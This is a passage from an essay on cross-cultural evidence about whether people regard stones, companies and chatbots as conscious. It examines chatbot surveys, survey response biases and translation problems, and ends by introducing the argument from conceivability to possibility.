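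To explain why this might be so, Huebner and colleagues cite work by Yoshihisa Kashima and others on what makes people regard a group as a single thing. One basis is the belief that its members share an underlying essence, and the other is agency. Participants in every culture that Kashima's team studied thought an individual was more of a single thing than a group when they judged by essence, but only the Western participants thought so when they judged by agency. East Asians were much more willing to treat a group as an agent.

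This explains the Hong Kong result only if people who credit a group with agency also credit it with feelings, and they may not. An American may readily say that a company has decided to close a factory and still think that the company felt nothing. The result is also hard to interpret because the gap between the two ratings can shrink either because people attribute more to groups or because they attribute less to individuals. Only the first would support the idea that group minds fit common sense better in Hong Kong. The language of the questions may also have mattered, since a student reading in a second language may not notice how odd it sounds in English to say that a company feels upset.

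More generally, it is hard to know what people mean when they attribute mental states to organisations. Huebner and colleagues themselves quote Daniel Dennett's view that everyday talk about mental states mixes sincere claims with figures of speech. Someone who agrees that a football club is sad after a defeat may mean only that its players and supporters are sad. Psychologists still debate whether people really perceive minds in organisations at all. Tang and Gray, in *Do Companies Think and Feel?*, conclude from their data that people can attribute an experiencing mind to an organisation. If they are right, the reluctance that Knobe and Prinz found is not a fixed feature of how people think about companies.

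The philosophers Sytsma and Machery raise a different objection to the Acme study. They argue that people may refuse to attribute feelings to a company only because it behaves and functions differently from a person. For example, it can't frown or be physically injured. We have to rule this out before concluding that people are applying a concept of conscious experience. The same doubt applies to the comparison with Hong Kong, where the students might have had a different idea of how companies work but the same idea of what it takes to feel something.

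This also limits what the comparison can tell us about Block's example, because a real company is not organised like a human mind. Nobody has arranged for its employees' messages to reproduce the activity of a brain. A functionalist can therefore agree that Microsoft feels nothing and still maintain that Block's imaginary nation would feel something. To test Block's intuition, researchers would have to describe his arrangement of people and radios and ask participants whether it would feel anything. They would also have to ask whether participants found a conscious nation unbelievable or unintelligible, since Block's readers can understand his story and still reject the idea that China would have a headache.

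## How people in different countries judge chatbots

Chatbots are easier to study than stones or companies, because people in many countries can talk with the same one before they judge it. In one of the best-known early surveys, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people, all in the United States, whether ChatGPT was capable of consciousness and of other mental states, such as reasoning and feeling emotions. According to the University of Waterloo, where Clara Colombatto teaches, two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness.

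"Some degree" covers both people who suspect a faint trace of experience in ChatGPT and people who think it is as conscious as they are. The result is compatible with the median of 5% in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, because someone who thinks something is 5% likely may well choose an answer slightly above "not at all".

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often were also more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Talking with the chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who already sensed a mind in it may have enjoyed talking with it more. The researchers left comparisons between countries to later studies.

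### Conversations with GPT-4o in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, conducted between August and October 2024, 1,100 people exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. The sample included 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. They wrote in a language of their country (English in Nigeria, Arabic in Egypt) about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers had instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or claim to have emotions.

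Afterwards, the participants rated the chatbot on ten attributes using five-point scales. The researchers took a rating of 4 or 5 to mean that a participant thought the chatbot had that attribute. By this standard, 75% of participants considered it conscious.

The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. The table compares the two kinds of answer.

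| Attribute | Rated the chatbot 4 or 5 | Mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

Participants wrote much more about how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

Under 0.5% of 1,100 people is at most five people. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the scales may prompt people to endorse traits they would not otherwise have thought of. This is probably part of the explanation, but the open questions were about seeming human, and people rarely give consciousness as a reason for judgments of that kind. For example, a woman explaining why she likes a new colleague will mention his jokes, even though she has no doubt that he is conscious.

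The percentages in the last column are also rough. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into categories. When two of the researchers sorted 100 participants' answers by hand, they often disagreed. Their average kappa was .28, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The 75% figure is also hard to interpret because the scale used the word "conscious". Gray and colleagues' survey suggests that people use that word for thinking as well as feeling. A participant might call a chatbot conscious because it remembered that she dislikes mushrooms. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for their respondents, which may be one reason their figures are so much lower.

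### Differences between the ten countries

Participants also rated the chatbot from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike"), and the countries fell into two groups. The average rating was 3.98 among participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 among those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

A finding about how humanlike people consider chatbots does not show whether they consider them conscious. Someone can think that a chatbot writes just like a person and be certain that it feels nothing, or think that an octopus is conscious but not at all humanlike.

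Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report the consciousness ratings only for all ten countries together. If 75% of 1,100 participants rated the chatbot conscious, that is 825 people. Even if all 600 people in the first group did so, at least 225 of the 500 in the second group (45%) must have done so too. If instead all 500 people in the second group did so, then so did 325 of the 600 in the first (54%). A large share of both groups must therefore have rated the chatbot conscious, but the total doesn't show which group did so more often. The researchers have put their data online, so anyone could work out the figure for each country.

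Even on the humanlike item, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average, was 1.19 in the first group and 1.25 in the second. Both are larger than the 0.69 difference between the averages.

Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. If we treat the ratings as normally distributed, the difference between the two people's ratings has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of √(1.19² + 1.25²), or about 1.73. The probability that the person from the first group gives the higher rating is then

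P = Φ(0.69 / 1.73) ≈ Φ(0.40) ≈ 0.655

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. So the person from the first group rates the chatbot as more humanlike about 65% of the time, when 50% would mean that there was no difference between the groups.

Real ratings are whole numbers, so many pairs would tie. If we round the difference to the nearest whole number, the first person gives a higher rating in about 54% of pairs, the same rating in 21% and a lower rating in 25%. If you knew only that one person lived in Brazil and the other in Germany, you would often be wrong about which of them found the chatbot more humanlike.

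The division into two groups also needs caution, because it was based on the averages themselves, and any ten countries sorted by score can be split into a higher and a lower group. All four countries in the lower group are also rich, so wealth could explain the gap as well as culture. Ratings did tend to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States (a correlation of .52), but with only ten countries, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = .127).

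Unlike Colombatto and Fleming, they found no significant difference between people who used AI more and those who used it less. Their result concerns how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### More humanlike design and ratings of consciousness

The second experiment gives direct evidence that a chatbot can seem more human without seeming more conscious. The researchers tested four versions of GPT-4o with 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The plainest version had a robot emoji, replied quickly and kept to the facts. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name (Alex, or a local equivalent). It used colloquialisms, varied the speed of its replies, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions.

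Participants rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher on the humanlike scale than the plainest one. Their ratings of its consciousness, intelligence and competence did not change significantly.

Design may still affect attributions of consciousness, because the researchers may not have varied the features that matter most. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, describes research in which autobiographical references, an emotional tone and phrases such as "I might be wrong" made people more inclined to attribute experiences to a language model. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' rules against deception kept the chatbot from claiming emotions in the first experiment. A chatbot that talks about its own past might affect judgments of consciousness more than one that uses emojis.

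Participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the most humanlike version of the chatbot significantly more humanlike than the plainest one, but the difference was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Japanese participants who talked to a version with the humanlike design but without the extra warmth trusted it less than the plainest version and were less inclined to use it again. This does not fit well with the idea that Japanese people readily accept humanlike machines.

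### The Global Dialogues surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are online discussions about AI, each with around a thousand people from dozens of countries. The organisation recruits participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for online research, and holds the discussions on the platform Remesh. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 36.3% of 1,023 participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

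The "or" in the question makes this figure hard to interpret. A user who felt that a chatbot understood her sadness could answer yes without wondering whether it was conscious. A chatbot can also seem conscious to someone who is sure that it isn't. The question didn't ask whether people believe their AI might be conscious, but the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* uses the result to claim that one in three do.

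A result from the fourth round is closer to a measure of belief. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, reports that three in ten participants had at some point thought their chatbot might be self-aware. But "at some point" covers both passing thoughts and settled beliefs.

The Collective Intelligence Project found its most striking cultural difference in responses to a sceptical statement that begins by calling AI a well-oiled machine and ends, "I do not believe in its consciousness". In Arabic-speaking groups, 93–100% of people agreed with it, compared with 19–22% in Southern European groups. The organisation puts the widest gap between cultures at 78 percentage points, although these figures imply a gap of up to 81.

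It gives no sizes for these groups, but they were probably small. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) examined seven rounds of the survey. The fourth had 1,050 participants in 57 countries, an average of about 18 per country.

Suppose only ten people in an Arabic-speaking group answered and all of them agreed. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that would agree runs from 69% to 100%. If two out of ten people in a Southern European group agreed, the interval runs from 3% to 56%. The intervals don't overlap, so even groups this small would provide good evidence of a difference if the researchers had decided in advance to compare them.

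But the organisation was reporting the widest gap it had found. Slachmuijlder mentions 230 population segments in the fourth round, and with that many, a few small ones will give extreme answers by chance. Several Arabic-speaking groups gave similar figures, which makes chance a less likely explanation, unless the groups shared members.

The participants were not a random sample, because they had signed up for online research, and the surveys reached far too few rural people. Researchers can correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting by country, gender and age, the 1,050 answers in the fourth round are about as informative as 233 answers from a random sample of the world's population. Hadfield is affiliated with the Collective Intelligence Project, whose data they assessed.

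Agnew suggests that scepticism about AI consciousness depends more on culture or religion than belief in it does. Sceptics' answers varied more between cultural groups (a divergence score of 0.327) than believers' did (0.239). Believers also tended to explain their view with a personal experience, such as a chatbot that had slowly changed its tone. Sceptics, one of whom wrote "It is just a bot," tended to say that AI consciousness was impossible.

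The questions may partly explain this contrast between experience and principle. The organisation asked what an AI had said or done to make it seem conscious, which encourages people to answer with an anecdote. People who have never had that impression have no such anecdote, so they can only give a general reason.

Another question, more relevant to what people can conceive of, asked participants how convincing various behaviours would be as signs of consciousness. Spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity would be at least somewhat convincing to 58.3% of them, learning and adapting over time to 54.3%, and statements of empathy to only 36.5%. Someone who can say what would convince her that an AI is conscious can presumably conceive of a conscious AI. Someone who finds none of these signs convincing may also be able to, but want better evidence.

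### Egyptians and other Arabic speakers

The two projects' findings on Arabic speakers seem to conflict. Egypt was among the countries where people found GPT-4o more humanlike, but Arabic speakers in the Global Dialogues almost unanimously rejected AI consciousness.

The most likely explanation is that the projects asked different questions. After a pleasant chat about cooking, an Egyptian may call the chatbot humanlike and still insist that it isn't conscious. Some tension remains, because the sceptical statement calls AI a machine and "machine-like" is the opposite of "humanlike" on the scale that the Egyptians used, but a chatbot can behave like a human and still be a machine.

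The conflict would be clearer if most Egyptians had also rated GPT-4o conscious, but the total for the ten countries doesn't show whether they did. Across those countries, 275 people did not rate it conscious, and they could include all 100 Egyptians in the sample. That would be surprising, but only the figures for Egypt can rule it out.

The two samples may also have differed, since Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries and Egyptians recruited by a panel company may not resemble the Arabic speakers on Prolific. The Egyptians were judging a chatbot they had just used, while the sceptical statement was about how the speaker would "always" see AI in general. A habit of agreeing and choosing high numbers could produce both results, because agreeing with the sceptical statement means denying that AI is conscious.

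Agnew's suggestion about religion is also plausible. Someone who thinks that only God can create a conscious being may reject AI consciousness however well a chatbot talks. Neither project reports testing this, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recorded each participant's religion and how religious they were. Their data could show whether more religious Egyptians rated the chatbot as less conscious but just as humanlike.

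### East Asian and Western views of social chatbots

Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine made a different comparison in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (*Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*). Companies design social chatbots for emotional connection. Their first experiment involved 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent.

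Students of European descent and students of East Asian descent both expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a friend more than one with a chatbot, but the difference was 2.85 standard deviations in the first group and 1.60 in the second. The students then read an exchange of messages after which one participant reported feeling emotionally connected to the other party. Some students learned that the other party was a chatbot, and some that it was a human. Students of both backgrounds approved more of the connection with a human, and the difference was again larger among students of European descent.

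These answers are about liking chatbots, so the researchers' questions about animism and anthropomorphism are more relevant here. The two groups did not differ significantly in animism, which is evidence against the idea that a belief in spirits explains the result. They differed in anthropomorphism, but overall anthropomorphism scores did not significantly explain why the East Asian students expected to enjoy the chatbot more.

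One item from the anthropomorphism scale, which asked to what extent the average robot has consciousness, explained part of the difference in expected enjoyment. The students of East Asian descent gave higher ratings on this item. In the researchers' model, this accounted for 0.06 points of the difference, or about a ninth, and left 0.49 points unexplained. The researchers picked out this item after seeing that the full scale did not explain the difference, which makes a chance result more likely.

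Unlike in most of the other experiments, everyone in this one lived in the same country, so national differences in wealth or in the chatbots on sale can't easily explain the result. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more than those born there (2.83 compared with 2.56). This suggests that upbringing plays some part, although recently emigrated families may differ in other ways from families that have been in Canada longer.

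In a second experiment, the researchers compared 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese adults living in East Asia with 360 adults in the United States. The East Asian participants again had more favourable attitudes to bonding with chatbots, and this time their greater tendency to anthropomorphise technology explained the difference. PsyPost notes that participants responded to hypothetical scenarios, and people may react differently to a real chatbot.

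That may be why Japan looks different in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, where it was in the same low group as the United States. Their participants judged a particular chatbot after using it, whereas Folk and colleagues asked about technology in general and about imagined conversations. The studies also overlap only in Japan and the United States, because GPT-4o was not accessible from China. Depending on which study we read, we could easily conclude that Japanese people are, or are not, especially ready to see human qualities in machines.

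### Present and future AI in five countries

All of these studies were mainly about existing technology. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, a talk about a survey of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, also covers future AI. People in these countries differed in how much consciousness they attributed to present AI, but their answers about future AI were more similar. The abstract does not identify which countries gave the higher ratings or report how large the differences were.

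If the result holds up, people in these countries disagree more about the systems they use today than about what AI may become. Within the United States, answers also depend on the year in question. When Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans about 2034 instead of the present, the median answer rose to 30%. A Briton who rates a chatbot lower than an Indian does may therefore be just as able to imagine a conscious machine.

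The answers about the future might also converge because people who have no idea what AI will be like in fifty years choose the middle of the scale, wherever they live.

People may also mean different things by "conscious" when they answer the two questions. In the survey, how much agency and how much experience people saw in AI both predicted whether they attributed consciousness to it, but experience was the better predictor for present AI and agency for future AI. So an Indian and a Briton who both expect future AI to be conscious may mainly agree that it will plan and act for itself, and may still disagree about whether it will feel anything.

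## Whether people differ in what they can conceive or in how they answer

Ratings of chatbots don't show who can imagine a conscious machine. The evidence about stones, robots and companies is similarly limited, because most of it concerns what people believe, what they say or how they treat things, and very little concerns what they can conceive of.

### What each kind of evidence measured

| Evidence | What it recorded |
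|---|---|
| Alec Keeper's answer about living stones | Speaking, and believing if he was sincere |
| John Duck's question to a stone | Treating |
| Chinese treatises on walls and tiles | Speaking |
| Funerals for dolls and Aibo robots | Treating |
| Surveys of attitudes to robots | Mostly liking |
| Ratings of the iCub robot's emotions | Believing, as people reported it |
| Mead's notes on children in Manus | Speaking |
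| Five-country questions about beetles, phones and rocks | Believing, as people reported it |
| American and Hong Kong judgements about groups | Speaking |
| Ratings of GPT-4o in ten countries | Believing, as people reported it |
| The Global Dialogues surveys | Passing impressions and agreement with a statement |

How people treat a thing is weak evidence even of what they believe about it. Luhrmann retells Godfrey Lienhardt's account of a Dinka man who is late for a meal and ties a knot in a tuft of grass to delay it. Lienhardt insisted that no Dinka thinks the knot guarantees the delay. The man is expressing a hope through an action, and he still hurries home. Someone who thanks an old doll at a temple may be doing something similar.

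A firm denial isn't evidence that people cannot conceive of what they deny. An atheist who is certain there is no God usually understands what believers think exists, and the Chan master Huihai rejected the Buddhahood of insentient things after working out what it would mean for dead donkeys. But people also say no to questions that make no sense to them, such as whether the number seven is jealous. When Arabic speakers in the Global Dialogues agreed that AI isn't conscious, they could have been rejecting an idea they understood or one that made no sense to them.

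The survey that asked people in seven countries whether they would feel uneasy "if robots really had emotions" came closer to testing what people can conceive, though mostly unintentionally. People in all seven countries gave ratings, which suggests that they could imagine robots having emotions, although it is possible to give a rating without imagining this.

### Words for "conscious" in Japanese and French

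A researcher who wants to know whether Japanese people think a robot is conscious might ask whether it has *kokoro*. English translators often render the word as "heart", but its meanings also include mind, wisdom, essence, attention and sincerity (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Kokoro", 1998). Kyoto University (2015), announcing a research project on the concept, lists "consciousness", "spirit" and "soul" as further translations and says that no English term corresponds accurately. Swanson (2007) asks whether such a broad concept might describe human experience better than English words that separate thinking from feeling.

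The breadth of the word *kokoro* makes survey answers hard to interpret. A woman who says that a robot has *kokoro* could mean that it feels pain, has a spirit or seems sincere.

Japanese also has a narrower word, *ishiki*. *« conscientia » の系譜* (Ōnishi, 2020), a history of the Latin term *conscientia*, uses *ishiki* for consciousness and *ryōshin* for moral conscience. Japanese speakers can therefore ask about consciousness without asking about the heart or the soul. But respondents in two surveys of Japanese views of robot minds may have answered different questions.

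The nearest French word, *conscience*, has a different problem. Smith explains in the lecture notes *Some Key Philosophical Words in English* that Pierre Coste used *conscience* for "consciousness" in his 1700 translation of John Locke, which gave the French word two meanings. A French speaker asked "Does this chatbot have a *conscience*?" may think the question is whether it knows right from wrong, and could answer no even if she thought it had feelings. The French wording could therefore lower the number of people who say yes, while *kokoro* could raise it.

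English is not a neutral standard either. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes points out in *—, yishi, duh, um in zavest* that "conscious" has had its present range of meaning for barely three centuries. Philosophers often explain consciousness as "experience", but *‘Experience’, ordinary and philosophical* (2023), a study of how people use the word, found that outside academic writing it mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events rather than to feelings. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) go further in *No Problem*, arguing from cross-cultural data that most people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. If they are right, respondents in every country may be answering a different question from the one researchers intended.

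People may be able to conceive of something they have no word for. *Problems with 'consciousness'* discusses whether ancient Greek philosophers could have formulated the modern puzzle of why brain processes come with an inner quality. It concludes that we can't settle this from their terminology and have to look at the arguments in which the terms appear. The same applies to a language with no exact equivalent of "conscious", whose speakers can still tell a story about a stone that was cold and wanted to be near the fire.

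Researchers can reduce these problems by translating carefully. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) translated ten English statements about a system's empathy into Chinese. Several people and AI systems translated the statements independently, bilingual experts agreed on one version, and other translators put it back into English as a check. The experts struggled with "The system seemed emotionally intelligent", and a second panel had to settle the wording. In some of the comparisons between countries, researchers asked about "consciousness", which is probably harder to translate.

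Questionnaires are usually translated from English, which may also affect the answers. Blasi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science*, note that most cognitive scientists and many of the people they study speak English, and argue that this distorts which questions researchers ask. Someone writing a questionnaire in Ojibwe might ask whether a stone had ever moved or answered.

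### Habits of agreeing and of choosing extremes

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which psychologists call acquiescence. Others favour the ends of the scale, which is called extreme responding. Both habits vary between countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey questions about family and gender roles, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Acquiescence is also more common among older people and people with less education. According to *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, Americans may choose the endpoints of agreement scales more often than Japanese people do.

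These effects can be larger than the differences researchers hope to explain. In *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity*, participants' cultural group (Western, South Asian, East Asian or South-East Asian) accounted for 9% of the variation in extreme responding and 11% of the variation in acquiescence. In the iCub study, being East Asian or Western accounted for only about 1% of the variation in animism. The comparison is rough because the samples differed.

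Suppose 100 people in each of two countries rate the statement "This chatbot is conscious" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In both countries, the opinions of 20 people match each point on the scale. In country A, everyone chooses the number that matches their opinion. In country B, half the people at each point below 5 choose the next number up because they like to agree.

| Rating | Country A | Country B |
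|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Share choosing 4 or 5 | 40% | 50% |

A newspaper could report that 50% of people in country B think the chatbot is conscious, compared with 40% in country A, even though the two populations have identical beliefs.

Extreme responding can have a similar effect. If 60 people choose 4 on a five-point scale and 40 choose 2, the average is 3.2. If they all move to the nearest end of the scale, 60 choose 5 and 40 choose 1, and the average rises to 3.4, although the share choosing 4 or 5 is still 60%.

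One remedy for acquiescence is to ask people to rate the opposite statement as well. In country B, "This chatbot is not conscious" would also get an average of 3.4. Reversing that score (6 − 3.4 = 2.6) and averaging it with the score for the original statement gives 3.0, the same as in country A.

Another remedy is to correct each person's answers for their habits in using the rating scale. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measured acquiescence as the average of each participant's 36 ratings and extreme responding as the share that were 1 or 5. It then subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided by the standard deviation of those ratings.

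This correction works for ratings of whether music sounds sweet or bitter, but it could give badly wrong results in a study of animism. Someone who believes that stones, trees, rivers and robots all have feelings will give high ratings throughout, and the correction would remove this belief as if it were a habit of giving high ratings. Researchers would have to measure that habit with questions about unrelated subjects, such as food or the weather.

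### Testing whether a scale works the same way in two countries

Psychologists also use a statistical test of "measurement invariance", which checks whether the questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in different groups. With one factor, the model behind the test is

answer*ⱼ* = *c*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ*F* + error*ⱼ*

As in factor analysis, *a*ⱼ is the loading of question *j* on the factor *F*. Here *F* is an attitude, such as how much feeling a person sees in a chatbot. The intercept *c*ⱼ is the expected answer from someone whose *F* is 0.

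The test has three steps. Configural invariance means the same questions belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance means the loadings are also equal, so a given difference in attitude produces the same difference in answers in both groups. Scalar invariance means the intercepts are equal too. People with the same attitude can be expected to give the same answers on average in both groups only if all three hold.

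If people in country B answer 0.4 points too high on one question out of ten, the intercepts for that question will differ and the test can detect it. But if they answer 0.4 points too high on all ten questions and the loadings are equal, the model can fit those answers just as well by keeping the intercepts the same and giving country B a higher average *F*. The scale then passes the test, and the habit of agreeing looks like a difference in belief.

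Schmidmaier and colleagues found support for all three kinds of invariance among 400 people who used either the English or the Chinese version of their scale. Both groups gave equivalent ratings to a system that behaved empathically, but the Chinese participants gave substantially higher ratings to one that did not. The researchers suggest that people in different cultures interpret a lack of empathy less consistently than its presence. A habit of agreeing could also produce this pattern, because ratings already near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

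One of the ten statements is "The system expressed emotions". If the researchers had tested only the unempathic system, they might have concluded that Chinese people are more inclined to see emotion in machines.

### Income, familiarity and who takes part

Income could affect ratings by changing how people use the scale. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that Americans with low incomes or little education tend to agree more, and warns that five-point scales aren't equivalent across ethnic groups. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used five-point scales in ten countries, and the four countries with the lower ratings were all rich.

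Acquiescence does not explain that gap well, though, because the scale ran from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike", so neither end meant agreement. A preference for high numbers could still have contributed.

Age is another possible explanation. Dreksler and colleagues cite research in which younger adults anthropomorphised more than older ones, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike ratings first rose with age and then fell. Their samples were nationally representative, so Egypt's average came from a younger group than Japan's. Lonely people also anthropomorphise more, so a country's average may partly reflect how many lonely people took part.

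Familiarity with the technology could matter too, although the two chatbot studies that examined it used different questions and had different results. People who know little about a technology may also picture something quite different when they answer, as some of the academics in Indiana and Osaka may have done.

Cultural differences in belief may still be real despite these problems. Dreksler and colleagues cite several studies in which people from countries such as China and Japan attributed minds to machines more than people from Western countries did. The comparison of students at one Canadian university also avoids many of these problems, because everyone lived in the same country. But even if a difference in belief remained after correcting for all of them, it would not be a difference in what people can conceive of.

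### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

Claims about spirits raise a further problem, because people may hold religious beliefs differently from beliefs about the weather. In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) tested whether ordinary people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu recognise such a difference. They used local counterparts of "think" and "believe", such as *rènwéi* and *xiāngxìn* in Mandarin.

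In the first study, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. Ten sentences were religious, such as "John [thinks / believes] that Jesus Christ died for human sins". The others were about ordinary facts, such as Brazil being in South America. In the second study, 388 people completed the same sentences in their own words.

The third study, with 328 people, kept the content of the belief the same. In one story, Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water is the cure. In another, Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. Participants then chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

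The table shows the regression coefficients. A higher coefficient means a stronger tendency to use "believe", or its counterpart, in the religious cases, and 0 means no difference.

| Country | Choosing a verb | Own words | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .24 | .20 | .15 |
| Ghana | .09 | .06 | .02 |
| Thailand | .27 | .14 | .15 |
| China | .19 | .17 | .11 |
| Vanuatu | .20 | .09 | .08 |

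Every difference was statistically significant except the one for Ghana in the last column. The results also count against two simpler explanations. People didn't use "believe" more for obscure facts than for famous ones, as they should have if the word merely signalled doubt. The devout Christians in Ghana and Vanuatu used it more for their own religion than for other people's, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it signalled disagreement.

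Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that religious and matter-of-fact beliefs are different attitudes and that people in many cultures know this. The second claim has better support, because the studies measured how people describe other people's beliefs. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, a later American study by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), has the same limitation. Its 1,843 participants distinguished beliefs that aim at accuracy from beliefs that serve other purposes, such as showing loyalty to a group, even when the content and certainty of the beliefs were the same. The researchers regard this as only indirect evidence about how belief itself works.

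If there are two attitudes, "spirits live in the mountains" could express either. One person may say it as part of a religious practice and never expect a mountain to do anything. Another may expect the mountain to punish people who litter on it, and plan her walk accordingly. Both would get the same score on the animism scale in the iCub study. Keeper's claim about his father's stone looks more like the matter-of-fact kind, because he supported it by saying he had seen the stone move.

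The weaker result in Ghana suggests that the mix may vary between societies. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think this result may be an accident of the experiment, and the difference did appear in a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates. But they also suggest that where people talk about the supernatural every day, many may hold religious ideas more matter-of-factly. People in two societies could then agree equally often that stones have spirits but mean it in different ways.

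### What a sincere statement about a chatbot expresses

Peters makes a related distinction between being ready to *say* that a chatbot is conscious and treating it as true in one's own reasoning. A member of a Replika forum may say so to show loyalty to the other members, without relying on the claim anywhere else.

Even someone who says in earnest that a chatbot is conscious may not fully believe it. She may accept the claim as a precaution without judging it true, because she thinks mistreating a conscious being is worse than being polite to a machine. Or she may sincerely say she believes it but link chatbots with words like "unaware" in a test of quick associations. Peters calls this an in-between belief. But a first-time user who knows little about AI may believe it fully and reasonably, because the chatbot talks like a person and she has seen no evidence against it. She would change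 her mind if she saw such evidence.

National averages combine all of these people. A country with many first-time users could have a high average because many people believe the chatbot is conscious, while another could have the same average because respondents think "yes" is the expected answer. Peters discusses only people who say chatbots are conscious, but people may also have different reasons for denying it. For example, someone may reject AI consciousness in a survey to show loyalty to a religion that reserves the creation of minds for God.

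A "yes" is generally more informative than a "no" about what people can conceive of. A user who pretends that her chatbot has feelings can conceive of it having them, even though she knows it doesn't and would answer "no" if asked.

### A direct test

Some studies come close to asking whether the idea of a conscious object makes sense to people. Children in one experiment judged whether "the door is sorry" was sensible or silly, and Knobe and Prinz asked adults whether sentences about a company's feelings sounded weird or natural. Neither question separates a false sentence from a meaningless one. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, who asked people whether science would someday fully explain various phenomena. People were more doubtful about those that involved subjective experience, but this doesn't show whether they can imagine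 a stone having such experience.

A direct test could use a short story in which a stone lies outside at night, feels cold and wishes for the sun. The story would avoid the word "conscious" and its translations. Participants would read or hear it, then say whether such a thing is true of some stones, false but possible, impossible or meaningless. Those who chose "impossible" would then say whether the laws of nature rule it out or it could not happen under any laws.

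They would also judge some comparison sentences.

| Sentence | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| This pebble weighs more than a house | False or impossible |
| This stone travelled faster than light | Impossible |
| This stone is north of Tuesday | Meaningless |

The comparison sentences are necessary because people use "meaningless" loosely. An English speaker may call a claim meaningless when they only think it is obviously false, and speakers of Japanese, Arabic or Ojibwe will use the nearest words in their own ways.

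Suppose 30% of people in Chicago and 10% in Osaka call the story of the cold stone meaningless. If 25% in Chicago and 5% in Osaka say the same about the heavy pebble, the gap is 20 percentage points both times, and Chicagoans probably call stories meaningless more readily. If hardly anyone in either city calls the pebble story meaningless, the gap for the cold stone would be some evidence of a difference in what people can conceive of.

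The researchers could then check whether participants had understood the story by asking what the stone would want if someone offered to put it beside a fire. A participant who calls the story meaningless but says the stone would want to be near the fire has understood it well enough to reason about it.

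## Whether imagining a conscious stone or machine shows that one is possible

Someone who can say what a cold stone would want has at least begun to conceive of a conscious stone. Many philosophers think that what we can conceive of is our main evidence about what is possible. If they are right, we could argue as follows:

1. It is conceivable that this stone is conscious.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
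3. So it is possible that this stone is conscious.

We can make the same argument about a machine by replacing "stone" with "machine". The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

"Possible" here means metaphysically possible, regardless of the laws of nature. So even if imagining a conscious stone or machine did show that one is possible, it wouldn't give an engineer reason to think she could build a conscious machine, or show that any actual stone is conscious.

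### Why conceiving might be a guide to possibility

David Hume thought that nothing we can clearly conceive is absolutely impossible. We can combine the ideas of gold and a mountain, so a golden mountain could exist. We can't form an idea of a mountain without a valley, so we judge such a mountain impossible.

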